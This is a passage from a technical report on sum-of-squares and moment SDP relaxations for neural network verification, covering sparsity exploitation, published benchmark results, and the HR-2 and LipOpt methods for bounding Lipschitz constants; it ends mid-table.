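Those values were too pessimistic but still valid lower bounds. On another problem, whose true minimum is 0, one of the two objective values that CSDP returned at order 30 was $+1.8 \times 10^{-7}$, which is not a valid lower bound.

Part of the cause is that the multipliers grow. In the first problem, the largest eigenvalue of $X$ rose from 160 at order 5 to 169,000 at order 9, while the bound shrank toward zero. The solver therefore has to compute a tiny number from very large ones that nearly cancel. At low orders, the solvers' results matched the exact values to several digits, so this may rarely matter for a network at order 2. Cases like the two identical neurons, whose multipliers grow without limit, would be exceptions.

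### Has anyone used these solvers on networks?

Low-rank solvers have been applied to neural network verification, but at order 1. *(DNN)²* (Zhang, Papalia and colleagues, 2026) represents each neuron by two non-negative numbers, its output $x$ and the slack $x - v$, and requires every entry of the order-1 matrix to be non-negative. These entries include the products of different neurons' constraints from which DeepSDP's slope constraint follows. This requirement makes the relaxation tighter than that of Raghunathan and colleagues, while the number of rows in the matrix stays proportional to the number of neurons.

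In tests on 100 ReLU networks, a method that represents the matrix by a factor with only two columns matched the exact optimum in 95% of cases. Its running time grew about linearly with the size of the network, while the interior-point solver's grew cubically.

The factored problem isn't convex, so its solver may stop at a point that is only locally optimal. The value there can be lower than the relaxation's optimum, and even lower than the true maximum, so it can't serve as an upper bound on the margin without a proof that the point is globally optimal. The proof consists of multipliers whose combined matrix has no negative eigenvalue. Because of the non-negativity conditions, these multipliers aren't unique, and the solver may return a set that fails this test when another set would pass. Zhang and colleagues therefore search the valid sets for one that makes the matrix's smallest eigenvalue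 as large as possible.

The order-2 solvers have not had a comparable test. Hou and colleagues tried theirs on problems such as binary optimization, knapsack problems and tensor factorization, and Wang and colleagues tried theirs on quadratic problems whose variables all have absolute value 1. Neither set of experiments includes a neural network.

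## How much does the layered structure of a network help?

The counts in the previous section assumed that any variable may interact with any other. In a feed-forward network, the conditions for one neuron involve only its own output and the outputs of the layer before it. The dense second-order moment matrix still has a row for every product of two neuron outputs, even when the neurons are five layers apart and no condition contains their product. Relaxations that exploit the limited interaction between variables, called correlative sparsity, replace the one large moment matrix with several small ones.

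### One small moment matrix per clique

Waki, Kim and colleagues (2006), in *Sums of squares and semidefinite program relaxations for polynomial optimization problems*, described the structure with a graph that has one node per variable. An edge joins two variables if they appear in the same monomial of the objective or in the same constraint, even in different terms. A clique is a set of nodes that are all joined to each other, and a maximal clique is one that no larger clique contains.

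The sparse relaxation of order $d$ keeps only the moments whose variables all lie in one clique. Each maximal clique has its own moment matrix, with one row for each monomial of degree at most $d$ in that clique's variables. Each constraint's localizing matrix uses only the variables of a clique that contains all of the constraint's variables. The matrices of different cliques are linked only through the moments of variables the cliques share.

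On the sum-of-squares side, the identity that proves the bound splits in the same way:

$$\gamma - c^\top y \;=\; \sum_l \Big(\sigma_{0,l} + \sum_i \sigma_{i,l}\, g_i + \sum_j \tau_{j,l}\, h_j\Big),$$

where the bracket for clique $l$ contains only the variables of that clique. The result is still a proof, since it is a special case of the identities that the dense relaxation searches for.

In lecture slides from 2021, Magron gives the example $x_1x_2 + x_2x_3 + \dots + x_{99}x_{100}$. Its graph is a path, so each clique contains two neighboring variables. The order-2 relaxation then needs 99 matrices with 6 rows each instead of one matrix with 5,151 rows. Lasserre (2006), in *Convergent SDP-Relaxations in Polynomial Optimization with Sparsity*, stated the saving in terms of $\kappa$, the largest number of variables in any one constraint or objective monomial. At order $d$, the largest matrix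 has on the order of $\kappa^d$ rows instead of $n^d$, and the number of unknown moments is on the order of $\kappa^{2d}$ instead of $n^{2d}$.

### Why the graph may need extra edges

Small matrices can each be consistent while no single distribution fits them all. Take four variables that each equal 1 or $-1$, and maximize

$$ab + bc + cd - da.$$

The maximum is 2, since the first three products can all equal 1 only if the four variables are equal, and then $da = 1$ too. The graph is a cycle of four nodes, and its maximal cliques are the pairs $\{a,b\}$, $\{b,c\}$, $\{c,d\}$ and $\{d,a\}$. Each pair has an actual probability distribution that gives its term the value 1. In these distributions, $a$ and $b$ always agree, $b$ and $c$ always agree, $c$ and $d$ always agree, and $d$ and $a$ always differ. Each variable is equally likely to be 1 or $-1$ in every distribution where it appears,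 so the distributions agree on all shared moments. The sparse bound is therefore 4 at every order.

Adding an edge between $a$ and $c$ fixes this. The cliques become $\{a,b,c\}$ and $\{a,c,d\}$, which now share the moment $\mathbb{E}[ac]$. At order 1, the bound drops to $2\sqrt2 \approx 2.83$. At order 2, the polynomial $q = 1 - ab - bc + ac$ satisfies $q^2 = 4q$ once the squared variables are replaced by 1. Therefore $\mathbb{E}[q] = \tfrac14\mathbb{E}[q^2] \ge 0$, which gives $\mathbb{E}[ab + bc] \le 1 + \mathbb{E}[ac]$. The other clique gives $\mathbb{E}[cd - da] \le 1 - \mathbb{E}[ac]$ in the same way. Adding the two inequalities bounds the sum by 2, so the bound is exact.

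A graph is chordal if every cycle of four or more nodes has a chord, which is an edge between two nodes that are not neighbors in the cycle. A chordal extension adds edges to a graph until it is chordal. This makes cliques larger, and a graph usually has many extensions. It is NP-hard to find one whose largest clique is as small as possible, but simple rules often find good ones. A chordal graph on $n$ nodes has at most $n$ maximal cliques (*Exploiting ideal-sparsity in the generalized moment problem*, 2022), so the number of matrices stays manageable.

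The cliques of a chordal graph can be ordered so that the variables each clique shares with earlier cliques all lie in a single one of them. This is called the running intersection property. The four pairs of the cycle cannot be ordered this way, because the last pair always shares both its variables with earlier pairs, but no single earlier pair contains both. When the property holds, genuine distributions on the cliques that agree on the overlaps always come from one joint distribution. One can sample from it by drawing the variables of the first clique, then drawing each later clique's new variables conditional on those it shares with an earlier clique. The existence of this joint distribution is also why sparse hierarchies can converge to the true optimum.

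At order 1, splitting the matrix into smaller ones does not loosen the bound. Suppose that some entries of a symmetric matrix are known, in a chordal pattern, and the rest are free. A 1984 theorem, restated in *CS-TSSOS* (Wang, Magron and colleagues, 2020), says that the free entries can be chosen to make the whole matrix positive semidefinite exactly when every block of known entries is positive semidefinite. No other condition of the Shor relaxation involves the free entries, so the small matrices give the same bound as the large one. *Exploiting Sparsity for Neural Network Verification* (Newton and Papachristodoulou, 2021) used this to speed up the first-order SDP of Fazlyab and colleagues without losing accuracy.

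This argument fails at order 2 because repeated entries in the dense matrix must also be equal, and the theorem does not guarantee that the free entries can satisfy those equations. So the sparse second-order bound can be looser than the dense one, though it is still at least as tight as the Shor bound.

### The cliques of a fully connected network

In a fully connected network, the inequality $x_j \ge v_j$ contains the output $x_j$ and every neuron of the previous layer, so it joins all of these variables to each other. Every two consecutive layers therefore form a clique. The graph is already chordal, and the running intersection property holds in the order of the layers, because the clique of layers $k$ and $k+1$ shares only layer $k$ with the earlier cliques.

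Each constraint contains only one layer and one neuron of the next, so Lasserre's $\kappa$ is the width of a layer plus one. In a deep network, however, cliques this small violate the running intersection property, because a clique containing the whole next layer would overlap with many earlier cliques at once. Joining whole pairs of layers avoids this but roughly doubles the number of variables per clique.

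In the earlier two-layer example, with $x = \mathrm{ReLU}(u)$, $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and the objective $y - \tfrac12 u$, the cliques are $\{u, x\}$ and $\{x, y\}$. The order-2 proof that $\mathbb{E}[y] = \mathbb{E}[x]$ used only $x$ and $y$, and the bound $\mathbb{E}[x] - \tfrac12\mathbb{E}[u] \le \tfrac12$ uses only $u$ and $x$. So the sparse relaxation, with two matrices of 6 rows each, gives the same exact bound of $\tfrac12$ as the dense matrix with 10 rows, provided that it imposes $x \ge 0$ in both cliques. Wang, Magron and colleagues define the relaxation so that each constraint is assigned to just one clique, and the proof fails if $x \ge 0$ is imposed only in $\{u, x\}$.

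A network with two inputs and eight hidden layers of eight neurons has 66 variables. The dense second-order matrix has 2,278 rows and contains 916,895 moments, so the linear system in an interior-point solver would take 6.7 TB of memory. In the sparse relaxation, the inputs and the first layer form a clique of 10 variables with a 66-row matrix. Each of the seven pairs of neighboring hidden layers forms a clique of 16 variables with a 153-row matrix. Together the cliques contain 31,451 different moments, so the linear system takes at most 8 GB. It takes less in practice because the entry for any two moments that never occur in the same clique is zero.

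Each additional layer of eight neurons adds a 153-row matrix and 4,350 moments, so memory and time grow roughly in proportion to the network's depth.

### Why wide layers are still too large

With two layers of $w$ neurons each, the moment matrix has about $2w^2$ rows and contains about $\tfrac23w^4$ moments. Doubling the width multiplies the number of moments by 16 and the memory for a dense linear system by 256.

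| Network | Variables | Rows, dense | Largest clique | Rows per clique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 input, 100 layers of 2 | 201 | 20,503 | 4 | 15 |
| 2 inputs, 8 layers of 8 | 66 | 2,278 | 16 | 153 |
| 2 inputs, 5 layers of 25 | 127 | 8,256 | 50 | 1,326 |
| 784 inputs, layers of 200, 100 and 50 | 1,134 | 644,680 | 984 | 485,605 |
| 784 inputs, 1 layer of 500 | 1,284 | 826,255 | 785 | 309,291 |

The last row uses the most favorable arrangement. If the output is substituted into the linear objective, no constraint contains two neurons of the last hidden layer, so there are 500 cliques, each with all 784 inputs and one hidden neuron. Each clique's matrix has 309,291 rows and takes about 765 GB. Together the 500 matrices take about 380 TB, compared with 5.5 TB for the single dense matrix, while the number of moments only drops from about 114 billion to 57 billion. The matrices stay this large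 however the hidden neurons are arranged, because the inputs always appear together in a clique.

Wang and colleagues estimate that a standard laptop can solve a dense second-order relaxation with at most about 24 variables, and they describe cliques of more than about 20 variables as intractable. With two layers per clique, the limit is 10 to 12 neurons per layer. Removing neurons that are always off shrinks the cliques without loosening the bound. Keeping an always-on neuron as a variable with the linear equation $x = v$ preserves the layered structure, but the neuron still counts toward the size of its cliques.

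Correlative sparsity has worked much better on other problems. Wang and colleagues mention power grid control problems with several thousand variables, where every clique contains fewer than 20 of them. A node in a power grid has only a few neighbors, whereas a neuron in a fully connected layer receives input from the whole previous layer.

Networks with fewer connections are a better match. Latorre, Rolland and Cevher, in *Lipschitz constant estimation of Neural Networks via sparse polynomial optimization*, bound how strongly a network can magnify a change in its input, and they report that sparse connections cut the computation significantly, especially for convolutional and pruned networks. (Each neuron of a convolutional layer sees only a small patch of the image, and pruning deletes connections after training.)

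However, chordal extension loses part of that gain. Suppose each hidden neuron takes a 3 by 3 patch of a 28 by 28 image as input. A neuron and its patch have only 10 variables, but the overlapping patches connect the pixels in a grid, and every chordal extension of a 28 by 28 grid contains a clique of at least 29 variables. Numbering the pixels column by column and joining all those whose numbers differ by at most 58 gives an extension with cliques of 59 pixels. Their matrices have 1,830 rows, down from 309,291, but each contains about 600,000 moments, which is still far beyond the laptop limit. Using the 10-variable cliques directly, without the extension, still gives a sound bound, but it may stay loose at every order, as in the example with four variables.

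*Verifying Properties of Binary Neural Networks Using Sparse Polynomial Optimization* combines sparsity with tighter first-order relaxations to verify binary networks.

### Term sparsity

A clique's matrix can sometimes be split further if few of the possible monomials occur in the problem. Here the graph has one node for each row of the moment matrix, i.e. for each monomial of degree at most $d$. As *CS-TSSOS* describes the construction, an edge initially joins two monomials if their product occurs in one of the problem's polynomials or is a perfect square. The graph then grows in steps, each with two parts:

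1. Support extension adds an edge between two monomials if some existing edge already has the same product. For example, if an edge joins $x_1$ and $x_2x_3$, then $x_1x_2x_3$ is in use, so $x_2$ and $x_1x_3$ also get an edge. For localizing matrices, the rule also multiplies by the terms of the constraint.
2. A chordal extension then adds the edges that are needed to split the matrix. The original version, *TSSOS* (2019), uses the largest extension it allows, called block closure: it joins every two monomials that some path connects, so each connected group becomes one block. *Chordal-TSSOS* (2020) uses smaller extensions.

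After each step, the relaxation requires only the blocks for the graph's cliques to be positive semidefinite. Further steps never loosen the bound, but they never make it tighter than that of the clique-based relaxation of the same order. With block closure, the term-sparse bound reaches the dense bound of the same order after finitely many steps. Smaller extensions give smaller blocks but may give looser bounds.

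Wang and colleagues illustrate the method with the unconstrained polynomial

$$1 + \sum_{i=1}^6 x_i^4 + x_1x_2x_3 + x_3x_4x_5 + x_3x_4x_6 + x_3x_5x_6 + x_4x_5x_6.$$

The dense matrix has 28 rows. Correlative sparsity groups the variables into two cliques, $x_1$ to $x_3$ and $x_3$ to $x_6$, whose matrices have 10 and 15 rows. Term sparsity splits the first matrix into blocks of 4, 2, 2 and 2 rows and the second into blocks of 5 and 10. A second step can undo much of this reduction. *Chordal and factor-width decompositions for scalable semidefinite and polynomial optimization* (Zheng, Fantuzzi and Papachristodoulou, 2021) reports an example with the same six block sizes in which the largest block grows to 15 rows at the second step.

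The two kinds of sparsity can't simply be applied one after the other, because the cliques share variables. Take $a^2 + ab + b^2 + bc + c^2 + c + 1$ at order 1, where $a$ and $b$ form one clique and $b$ and $c$ the other. In the second clique, edges join $1$ to $c$ and $c$ to $b$, so block closure joins $1$ to $b$ and the relaxation uses the moment $\mathbb{E}[b]$. The first clique also contains $b$, but its own terms don't join $1$ to $b$. Without that edge in the first clique's graph, the hierarchy may no longer converge, so Wang and colleagues add it. Their combined method handled problems with up to about 6,000 variables on a laptop.

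For a ReLU network, term sparsity helps much less. In a clique of two hidden layers of eight neurons, with every weight nonzero, the ReLU conditions contain each variable on its own, its square, and every product of two neurons in different layers, but no product of two neurons in the same layer. After the first step with block closure, the 153 rows split into one block of 97 and 56 blocks of one row, one for each product of two neurons in the same layer. The block of 97 contains the rows for all 16 single neurons, so the product of any two neurons is now in use. The second step therefore joins the 56 remaining monomials to $1$, and the matrix is a single block of 153 rows again.

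This happens in every fully connected ReLU network. As Zheng and colleagues explain, the blocks that remain at the end reflect only the cliques and the sign symmetries, which are ways to flip the signs of some variables without changing any of the polynomials. Flipping the sign of a neuron's output changes the condition $x_j \ge 0$, so no sign symmetry of a ReLU network involves its neurons. Flipping an input with a nonzero weight changes $x_j \ge v_j$. Keeping the blocks small requires stopping early or using smaller extensions, and either can loosen the bound. Newton and Papachristodoulou point out the general risk that a polynomial with few terms may be a sum of squares only when the decomposition includes monomials that the sparse version leaves out.

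### Tests on random networks

Newton and Papachristodoulou applied both kinds of sparsity to network verification in a 2022 preprint and, with partly different tests, in the version published in *Automatica* in 2023. For each face of the region that is to enclose the outputs, they search for the smallest $\gamma$ for which an identity of Putinar's form exists. (They name the method after the Positivstellensatz, but their certificate has no products of inequalities and no multiplier on $\gamma - c^\top y$.) Each multiplier uses only the variables of two consecutive layers. They treat the outputs as separate variables, so a network with $\ell$ hidden layers has $\ell + 1$ cliques.

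They use the word "order" differently from this report. They call constant multipliers "order zero", or the minimum order, which corresponds to order 1 of the hierarchy here. Their "second order" means quadratic multipliers. In their worked example, the monomials in each multiplier's matrix are $1$ and the variables of one clique, which corresponds to order 2 of the sparse hierarchy.

The networks had random Gaussian weights, and all tests ran on a 4-core Intel Xeon processor with 16 GB of memory. The TSSOS package, introduced by Magron and Wang (2021), built the SDPs, and the interior-point solver MOSEK solved them. The comparisons included DeepSDP and NNPsatz, an earlier method by the same authors that uses the same form of certificate but doesn't exploit sparsity. To test how the methods scale, they enlarged the network until solving the SDP took more than 1,000 seconds.

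The first tests varied the depth of networks with one input, one output and two neurons per layer. With constant multipliers, the sparse method scaled much better than DeepSDP and NNPsatz. With quadratic multipliers, it still scaled better than NNPsatz but was slower than DeepSDP in the preprint. In the journal version, where the input lay between 0.5 and 1.5, it performed about as well as DeepSDP and LayerSDP, another first-order method that exploits the layers. Only the preprint includes a test with eight neurons per layer, and there the quadratic version scaled poorly on ReLU networks. Going from two to eight neurons per layer increases the cliques from 4 variables to 16 and the moments per clique from 70 to 4,845.

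**Width.** These networks had 100 layers, and the number of neurons per layer grew. On ReLU networks, the sparse method again scaled better than DeepSDP, while NNPsatz exceeded the time limit beyond two neurons per layer. This is plausible given the number of moments. At order 1, a network with one input and 100 layers of two neurons has 20,503 different moments in the dense relaxation and 901 in the sparse one, and sum-of-squares software typically imposes one equation per moment.

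**Accuracy.** The preprint tested the sparse method on a ReLU network with two inputs, two outputs and eight layers of eight neurons, with both inputs ranging over $[5, 15]$. With constant multipliers, the method gave the same bounds as DeepSDP. With quadratic multipliers, the region it computed came close to the true set of outputs, and Newton and Papachristodoulou describe these bounds as near optimal. The journal version repeated the test on a five-layer network and reached the same conclusion, and LayerSDP also matched DeepSDP there.

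The matrix theorem predicts the equality at constant multipliers for a first-order SDP with the same constraints. DeepSDP can also include slope constraints between pairs of neurons, but either the comparison left these out or they made no visible difference. Newton and Papachristodoulou omit them from their own method because the number of such constraints grows quadratically with the number of neurons, and because constraints between distant layers would destroy the sparsity.

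The improvement from quadratic multipliers took a lot of computation. The journal version lists solving times in seconds for its three accuracy tests and includes two verifiers that don't use SDPs: α-β-CROWN, which won the 2022 International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, and DeepPoly, which is very fast but gives much looser bounds.

| Method | ReLU, 5 layers of 8 | Sigmoid, 5 layers of 25 | Tanh, 12 layers of 5 |
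|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, quadratic multipliers | 688 | too expensive | 462 |
| Sparse, constant multipliers | 3.3 | 71.0 | 2.0 |
| DeepSDP | 3.9 | not applicable | not applicable |
| LayerSDP | 15.5 | not tested | not tested |
| α-β-CROWN | 4.7 | 38.9 | 208 |
| DeepPoly | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.2 |

On the 40-neuron ReLU network, quadratic multipliers took about 200 times as long as constant ones. The second column shows the method's limit on this machine. With 25 neurons per layer, a clique has 50 variables and 316,251 moments at order 2, and Newton and Papachristodoulou had to use constant multipliers.

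These tests are evidence that the sparse second order can be much tighter than the first on small networks, but none of the networks were trained. Random weights may make the problem easier or harder than trained weights do. The input range also matters. When both inputs lie between 5 and 15 and the biases are small in comparison, a first-layer neuron is undecided only if its two weights have opposite signs and neither is more than three times as large as the other. The probability of this is about 30% for independent Gaussian weights with mean zero, so most first-layer neurons are probably decided before the SDP starts. The preprint lists tests on real networks as future work.

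### Sigmoid and tanh networks

The same framework covers activation functions that aren't piecewise linear, such as the sigmoid $\phi(v) = 1/(1+e^{-v})$ and the hyperbolic tangent (tanh). Both are smooth S-shaped curves with no exact polynomial description like that of the ReLU, so Newton and Papachristodoulou enclose the curve in a region that quadratic inequalities can describe. The simplest such inequality for the sigmoid is

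$$\big(\phi - \tfrac12\big)\big(\tfrac14v + \tfrac12 - \phi\big) \ge 0.$$

It places $\phi$ between the horizontal line at $\tfrac12$ and the curve's tangent line at $v = 0$, with the tangent line above for positive $v$ and below for negative $v$. A region between two crossing lines is called a sector. This one is loose, because at $v = 4$ it allows any value from $0.5$ to $1.5$, while the true value is about $0.98$.

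They tighten the enclosure by using two sectors whose lines cross at points on the curve, one at $v = m$ and the other at $v = -m$, for a chosen number $m$. For the first, the lower line runs from the crossing point to the end of the curve at the largest value that $v$ can take, which interval arithmetic supplies. The upper line passes through the crossing point and touches the curve at a point $a$ further to the left. To find $a$, they solve

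$$\phi(a)\big(1 - \phi(a)\big) = \frac{\phi(m) - \phi(a)}{m - a}$$

numerically, where the left side is the slope of the sigmoid at $a$. The second sector mirrors the first. Each neuron now has two quadratic inequalities instead of one, which makes the SDP larger, but they contain only the neuron's input and output, so the cliques stay the same.

For these networks, unlike ReLU networks, raising the order can at best bring the bound down to the largest output that the enclosing sectors and interval bounds allow. That value may exceed the network's true maximum, and only a tighter enclosure can close the remaining gap.

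In the scaling tests with 100 layers, the sparse method handled sigmoid and tanh networks that were far too large for NNPsatz, and α-β-CROWN took more than 1,000 seconds even with one neuron per layer. In the journal version's accuracy tests, the sparse method gave tighter bounds than α-β-CROWN and DeepPoly on the sigmoid network (with constant multipliers) and the tanh network. The preprint's test used a larger sigmoid network, with ten layers of fifty neurons, and compared the bounds only with interval arithmetic. The bounds were tight, but the network's output hardly varied over the allowed inputs, as can happen in deep sigmoid networks with random weights. This is weak evidence that the bounds would be tight for networks whose outputs depend more on their inputs.

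## What can be done when the full second order does not fit?

In a wide fully connected network, even the second-order matrix of a single clique can be too large to solve for. A compromise is to keep the first-order matrix, which connects all the variables, and add second-order matrices only for small groups of them, each of which takes very little computation. *Semialgebraic Optimization for Lipschitz Constants of ReLU Networks* introduced a relaxation of this type called the second-order heuristic relaxation (HR-2). It bounds a network's Lipschitz constant, which needs its own polynomial description.

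### The Lipschitz constant as a polynomial problem

Let $f(u)$ be the margin by which a wrong class beats the right one at the input $u$. A Lipschitz constant for $f$ on some region is a number $L$ such that

$$|f(u) - f(u')| \;\le\; L\,\max_i |u_i - u_i'| \quad \text{for all } u, u' \text{ in the region.}$$

Let $L$ be an upper bound on the margin's Lipschitz constant in the $\ell_\infty$ norm over a region. If no pixel changes by more than $\varepsilon$, the margin can rise by at most $\varepsilon L$, so the bound certifies every image whose margin is below $-\varepsilon L$, provided that the region also contains the changed images. A single Lipschitz bound can certify thousands of images, while direct verification solves a new problem for each one.

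If every input can move by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$, $f$ rises the most when each input moves in the direction that increases $f$. The rise is then $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. This sum is the dual norm of the gradient, and its maximum over the region is the smallest Lipschitz constant $L$. Absolute values aren't polynomials, but $|g|$ is the maximum of $tg$ over $t$ between $-1$ and $1$, so we can find $L$ by maximizing $t^\top \nabla f(u)$ over the inputs $u$ and a vector $t$ with entries in $[-1, 1]$.

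For a network with one hidden layer, $f(u) = a^\top \mathrm{ReLU}(Wu + b)$ plus a constant. The chain rule gives

$$t^\top \nabla f(u) = t^\top W^\top \mathrm{diag}(s)\, a = \sum_{i,j} W_{ji}\,a_j\; t_i s_j,$$

where $s_j$ is the slope of the ReLU at neuron $j$, which is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. The slope has an exact polynomial description too:

$$s(s - 1) = 0, \qquad \big(s - \tfrac12\big)\,v \ge 0.$$

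The equation forces $s$ to be 0 or 1. The inequality then requires $s = 1$ if $v > 0$ and $s = 0$ if $v < 0$, and allows both values if $v = 0$.

The ReLU has no derivative at $v = 0$, and the chain rule can fail for functions with kinks. The paper gives the example of $\max(y_1, y_2)$ with $y_1 = y_2 = u$. The result is $u$, with slope 1, but a program that assigns the maximum a slope of 0 whenever its arguments are equal would compute a slope of 0 everywhere. Allowing both 0 and 1 as slopes at $v = 0$ avoids this problem for ReLU networks, and the paper proves that the maximum of the polynomial problem is a valid Lipschitz constant.

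The maximum may be larger than the smallest Lipschitz constant. For example, the function $\mathrm{ReLU}(u) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-u)$ equals $u$, so its smallest Lipschitz constant is 1. But at $u = 0$ the conditions allow both neurons to have slope 1, so the maximum is 2. This happens only by coincidence, such as when two neurons switch at exactly the same inputs.

### LipOpt, the linear-programming alternative

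Latorre and colleagues had already proposed LipOpt, a polynomial method for Lipschitz constants. It replaces the two conditions on the slope with $0 \le s \le 1$, so it applies to any activation function whose slope stays in that range. Their theorem requires a differentiable activation function, which formally excludes the ReLU, but the bound also holds for ReLU networks because the ReLU's slopes, 0 and 1, lie in the interval.

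Dropping $(s - \tfrac12)v \ge 0$ loosens the bound because this constraint links the slopes to the input. Without it, the problem allows every combination of neurons to be on, including combinations that no input can produce. Allowing slopes between 0 and 1 does not loosen the bound further, because the objective is linear in each $s_j$ separately, so its maximum over the interval is always reached at 0 or 1.

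For example, take

$$f(u) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(u - \tfrac12\big) - \mathrm{ReLU}\big(-u - \tfrac12\big), \qquad -1 \le u \le 1.$$

The first neuron is on only above $\tfrac12$ and the second only below $-\tfrac12$, so they are never on together. The slope of $f$ is $s_1 + s_2$, so it is at most 1. LipOpt allows $s_1 = s_2 = 1$, so its bound can never go below 2.

LipOpt searches for the Krivine–Stengle certificates described earlier, which need only a linear program. In the example, the certificate is $2 - s_1 - s_2 = (1 - s_1) + (1 - s_2)$. A proof that the product of two slopes is at most 1 needs a product of constraints:

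$$1 - s_1s_2 = (1 - s_1) + s_1(1 - s_2).$$

LipOpt-$k$ allows up to $k$ factors in each product. $k$ must be at least the degree of the objective, which is the number of hidden layers plus one, so the smallest useful $k$ is 2 for one hidden layer and 3 for two.

With 784 inputs and 100 hidden neurons, there are about 1.5 million products of constraints at level 2 and over 900 million at level 3. To reduce this number, LipOpt, the method of Latorre and colleagues, only multiplies constraints on variables in the same group. Each group contains one neuron in the last hidden layer and every earlier variable that feeds into it. This helps most when neurons have few connections. If the network isn't fully connected, the groups may violate the running intersection property. The bounds then remain valid but may not converge to the maximum of the relaxed problem.

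The method was tested on a fully connected MNIST network with hidden layers of 300 and 100 neurons, from which 95% of the weights had been removed without loss of accuracy. The lower bound in the table is the largest gradient norm among 50,000 random inputs.

| Method | Lipschitz constant for one output |
|---|---|
| Sampled lower bound | 84.2 |
| LipOpt-4 | 88.3 |
| LipOpt-3 | 94.6 |
| Shor relaxation of the same problem | 98.8 |
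| Product of the layers' Lipschitz constants | 691.5 |

LipOpt-4 is within 5% of the lower bound, so ignoring which neurons can be on together loosens the bound by at most 5% on this network. Another SDP method, LipSDP, measures changes to the input by their Euclidean length. Converting its bound to one for the largest change in any pixel multiplies it by the square root of the number of inputs, a factor of 28 for these images. Latorre and colleagues left LipSDP out of this comparison because it would not have been competitive.

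### HR-2: one large matrix and many tiny ones

HR-2 keeps the link between the slopes and the input. It treats the neuron inputs $v_j$ as variables of their own, next to the network inputs $u_i$, the directions $t_i$ and the slopes $s_j$. Most constraints then contain only one or two variables. The exception is the affine equation $v = Wu + b$, which contains all the network inputs and would force them into one clique. HR-2 combines three kinds of conditions:

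1. The first-order moment matrix over all the variables must be positive semidefinite.
2. Each pair $\{s_j, v_j\}$ and each pair $\{u_i, t_i\}$ gets a second-order moment matrix with 6 rows. The constraints within a pair get localizing matrices with 3 rows.
3. The affine equations hold only at the lowest order, as $\mathbb{E}[v_j - W_ju - b_j] = 0$ and $\mathbb{E}[(v_j - W_ju - b_j)^2] = 0$, where $W_j$ is row $j$ of $W$.

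Expanding the square in the last condition produces moments such as $\mathbb{E}[u_1u_2]$, which don't occur in any pair, so HR-2 needs the full first-order matrix.

Every real input gives a solution to these conditions, so the bound is sound. The conditions also include all those of the Shor relaxation, so HR-2 is never looser than that relaxation. For the digit classifier with 784 inputs and 500 hidden neurons, the large matrix has 2,569 rows, and the 1,284 small matrices together add fewer than 12,000 moments to its 3.3 million. A full second-order matrix would have about 2.1 million rows, even after eliminating the $v_j$.

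To see what the pairs add, consider the localizing matrix of $(s - \tfrac12)v \ge 0$ with the test polynomials $s$ and $1 - s$. Since $s^2 = s$, we have

$$s^2\big(s - \tfrac12\big)v = \tfrac12\,sv, \qquad (1-s)^2\big(s - \tfrac12\big)v = -\tfrac12\,(1-s)v,$$

and therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[sv] \ge 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}[(1-s)v] \le 0.$$

The neuron's input must be non-negative on average when the neuron is on and non-positive on average when it is off. The Shor relaxation only requires $\mathbb{E}[sv] - \mathbb{E}[(1-s)v] \ge 0$, so a large surplus in one case can offset a violation in the other.

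In the example with two neurons, the slope of $f$ is never negative, so we can fix $t = 1$ and maximize $\mathbb{E}[s_1 + s_2]$. Swapping the neurons and replacing $u$ with $-u$ leaves the problem unchanged, so we can average any solution with its mirror image and assume that $\mathbb{E}[u] = 0$ and $\mathbb{E}[s_1] = \mathbb{E}[s_2] = p$. The variance of $s_1$ is $p(1-p)$ and the variance of $u$ is at most 1, so $\mathbb{E}[s_1u] \le \sqrt{p(1-p)}$.

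The Shor relaxation requires $\mathbb{E}[s_1u] \ge \tfrac p2 - \tfrac14$, which limits $p$ to about 0.947 and gives a bound of about 1.89. HR-2 requires $\mathbb{E}[s_1u] \ge \tfrac p2$, which limits $p$ to 0.8 and gives a bound of 1.6. Both values are attainable.

Raising the order of the pairs' matrices would not improve the bound of 1.6, because the matrices that give it can come from real distributions, which satisfy the conditions of every order. In the distribution for the first neuron's pair, $\{s_1, v_1\}$, the neuron is on with probability 0.8, with $u = \tfrac12$, and off with probability 0.2, with $u = -2$. Then $u$ has mean 0 and mean square 1, as the large matrix requires. The value $u = -2$ lies outside the allowed range, but the pair doesn't contain the constraint on $u$. The second neuron's distribution is the mirror image of this one, and the matrix for $u$ itself comes from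 a third distribution, with $u = \pm1$.

The paper sketches an argument that imposing the affine equations at the lowest order is enough as the order of the small matrices grows. The argument assumes that all the matrices come from a single joint distribution, which isn't the case here.

Larger groups do help. Suppose that we put $u$ and $s_1$ in one group, together with the constraint on $u$. Then the second-order conditions imply $\mathbb{E}[(1 - s_1)(u + 1)] \ge 0$, so $u$ is at least $-1$ on average when the neuron is off. Combining this with $\mathbb{E}[s_1u] \ge \tfrac p2$ gives

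$$0 = \mathbb{E}[u] \ge \tfrac p2 - (1 - p),$$

so $p \le \tfrac23$.

| Relaxation of the two-neuron example | Bound |
|---|---|
| Slopes without the link to the input (LipOpt at any level) | 2 |
| Shor | 1.89 |
| HR-2 | 1.6 |
| Second order on $\{u, s_1\}$ and $\{u, s_2\}$ | at most 1.33 |
| True value | 1 |

### Tests on random and trained networks

The experiments in the paper ran on a laptop with 8 GB of memory. The first set used random networks with 80 inputs and 80 hidden neurons, whose weight matrices had nonzero entries only in a band around the diagonal, so a wider band means a denser network. The "global" constants cover inputs between $-10$ and $10$. The table shows results for one random network at each band width, with the solver's running time in parentheses. The lower bound again comes from 50,000 random points.

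| Band width | HR-2 | LipOpt-3 | LipOpt-4 | Sampled lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.45 (3 s) | 1.55 (2 s) | 1.43 (128 s) | 1.05 |
| 40 | 2.05 (8 s) | 2.86 (10 s) | out of memory | 1.56 |
| 60 | 2.41 (9 s) | 3.85 (21 s) | out of memory | 1.65 |
| 80 | 2.68 (10 s) | 4.68 (71 s) | out of memory | 1.86 |

LipOpt is competitive on sparse networks but falls behind on denser ones. Averaged over ten random networks of this size, HR-2 and the Shor relaxation gave nearly the same global bounds, so most of HR-2's advantage over LipOpt-3 didn't come from the second-order matrices. HR-2 was clearly tighter than the Shor relaxation only for local Lipschitz constants, where each input could move by 0.1, and only on the denser networks. It took about five times as long.

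The second-order matrices helped more on a trained network, the digit classifier with 784 inputs and 500 hidden neurons. LipOpt-3 ran out of memory on it.

| Region | HR-2 | Shor | Sampled lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
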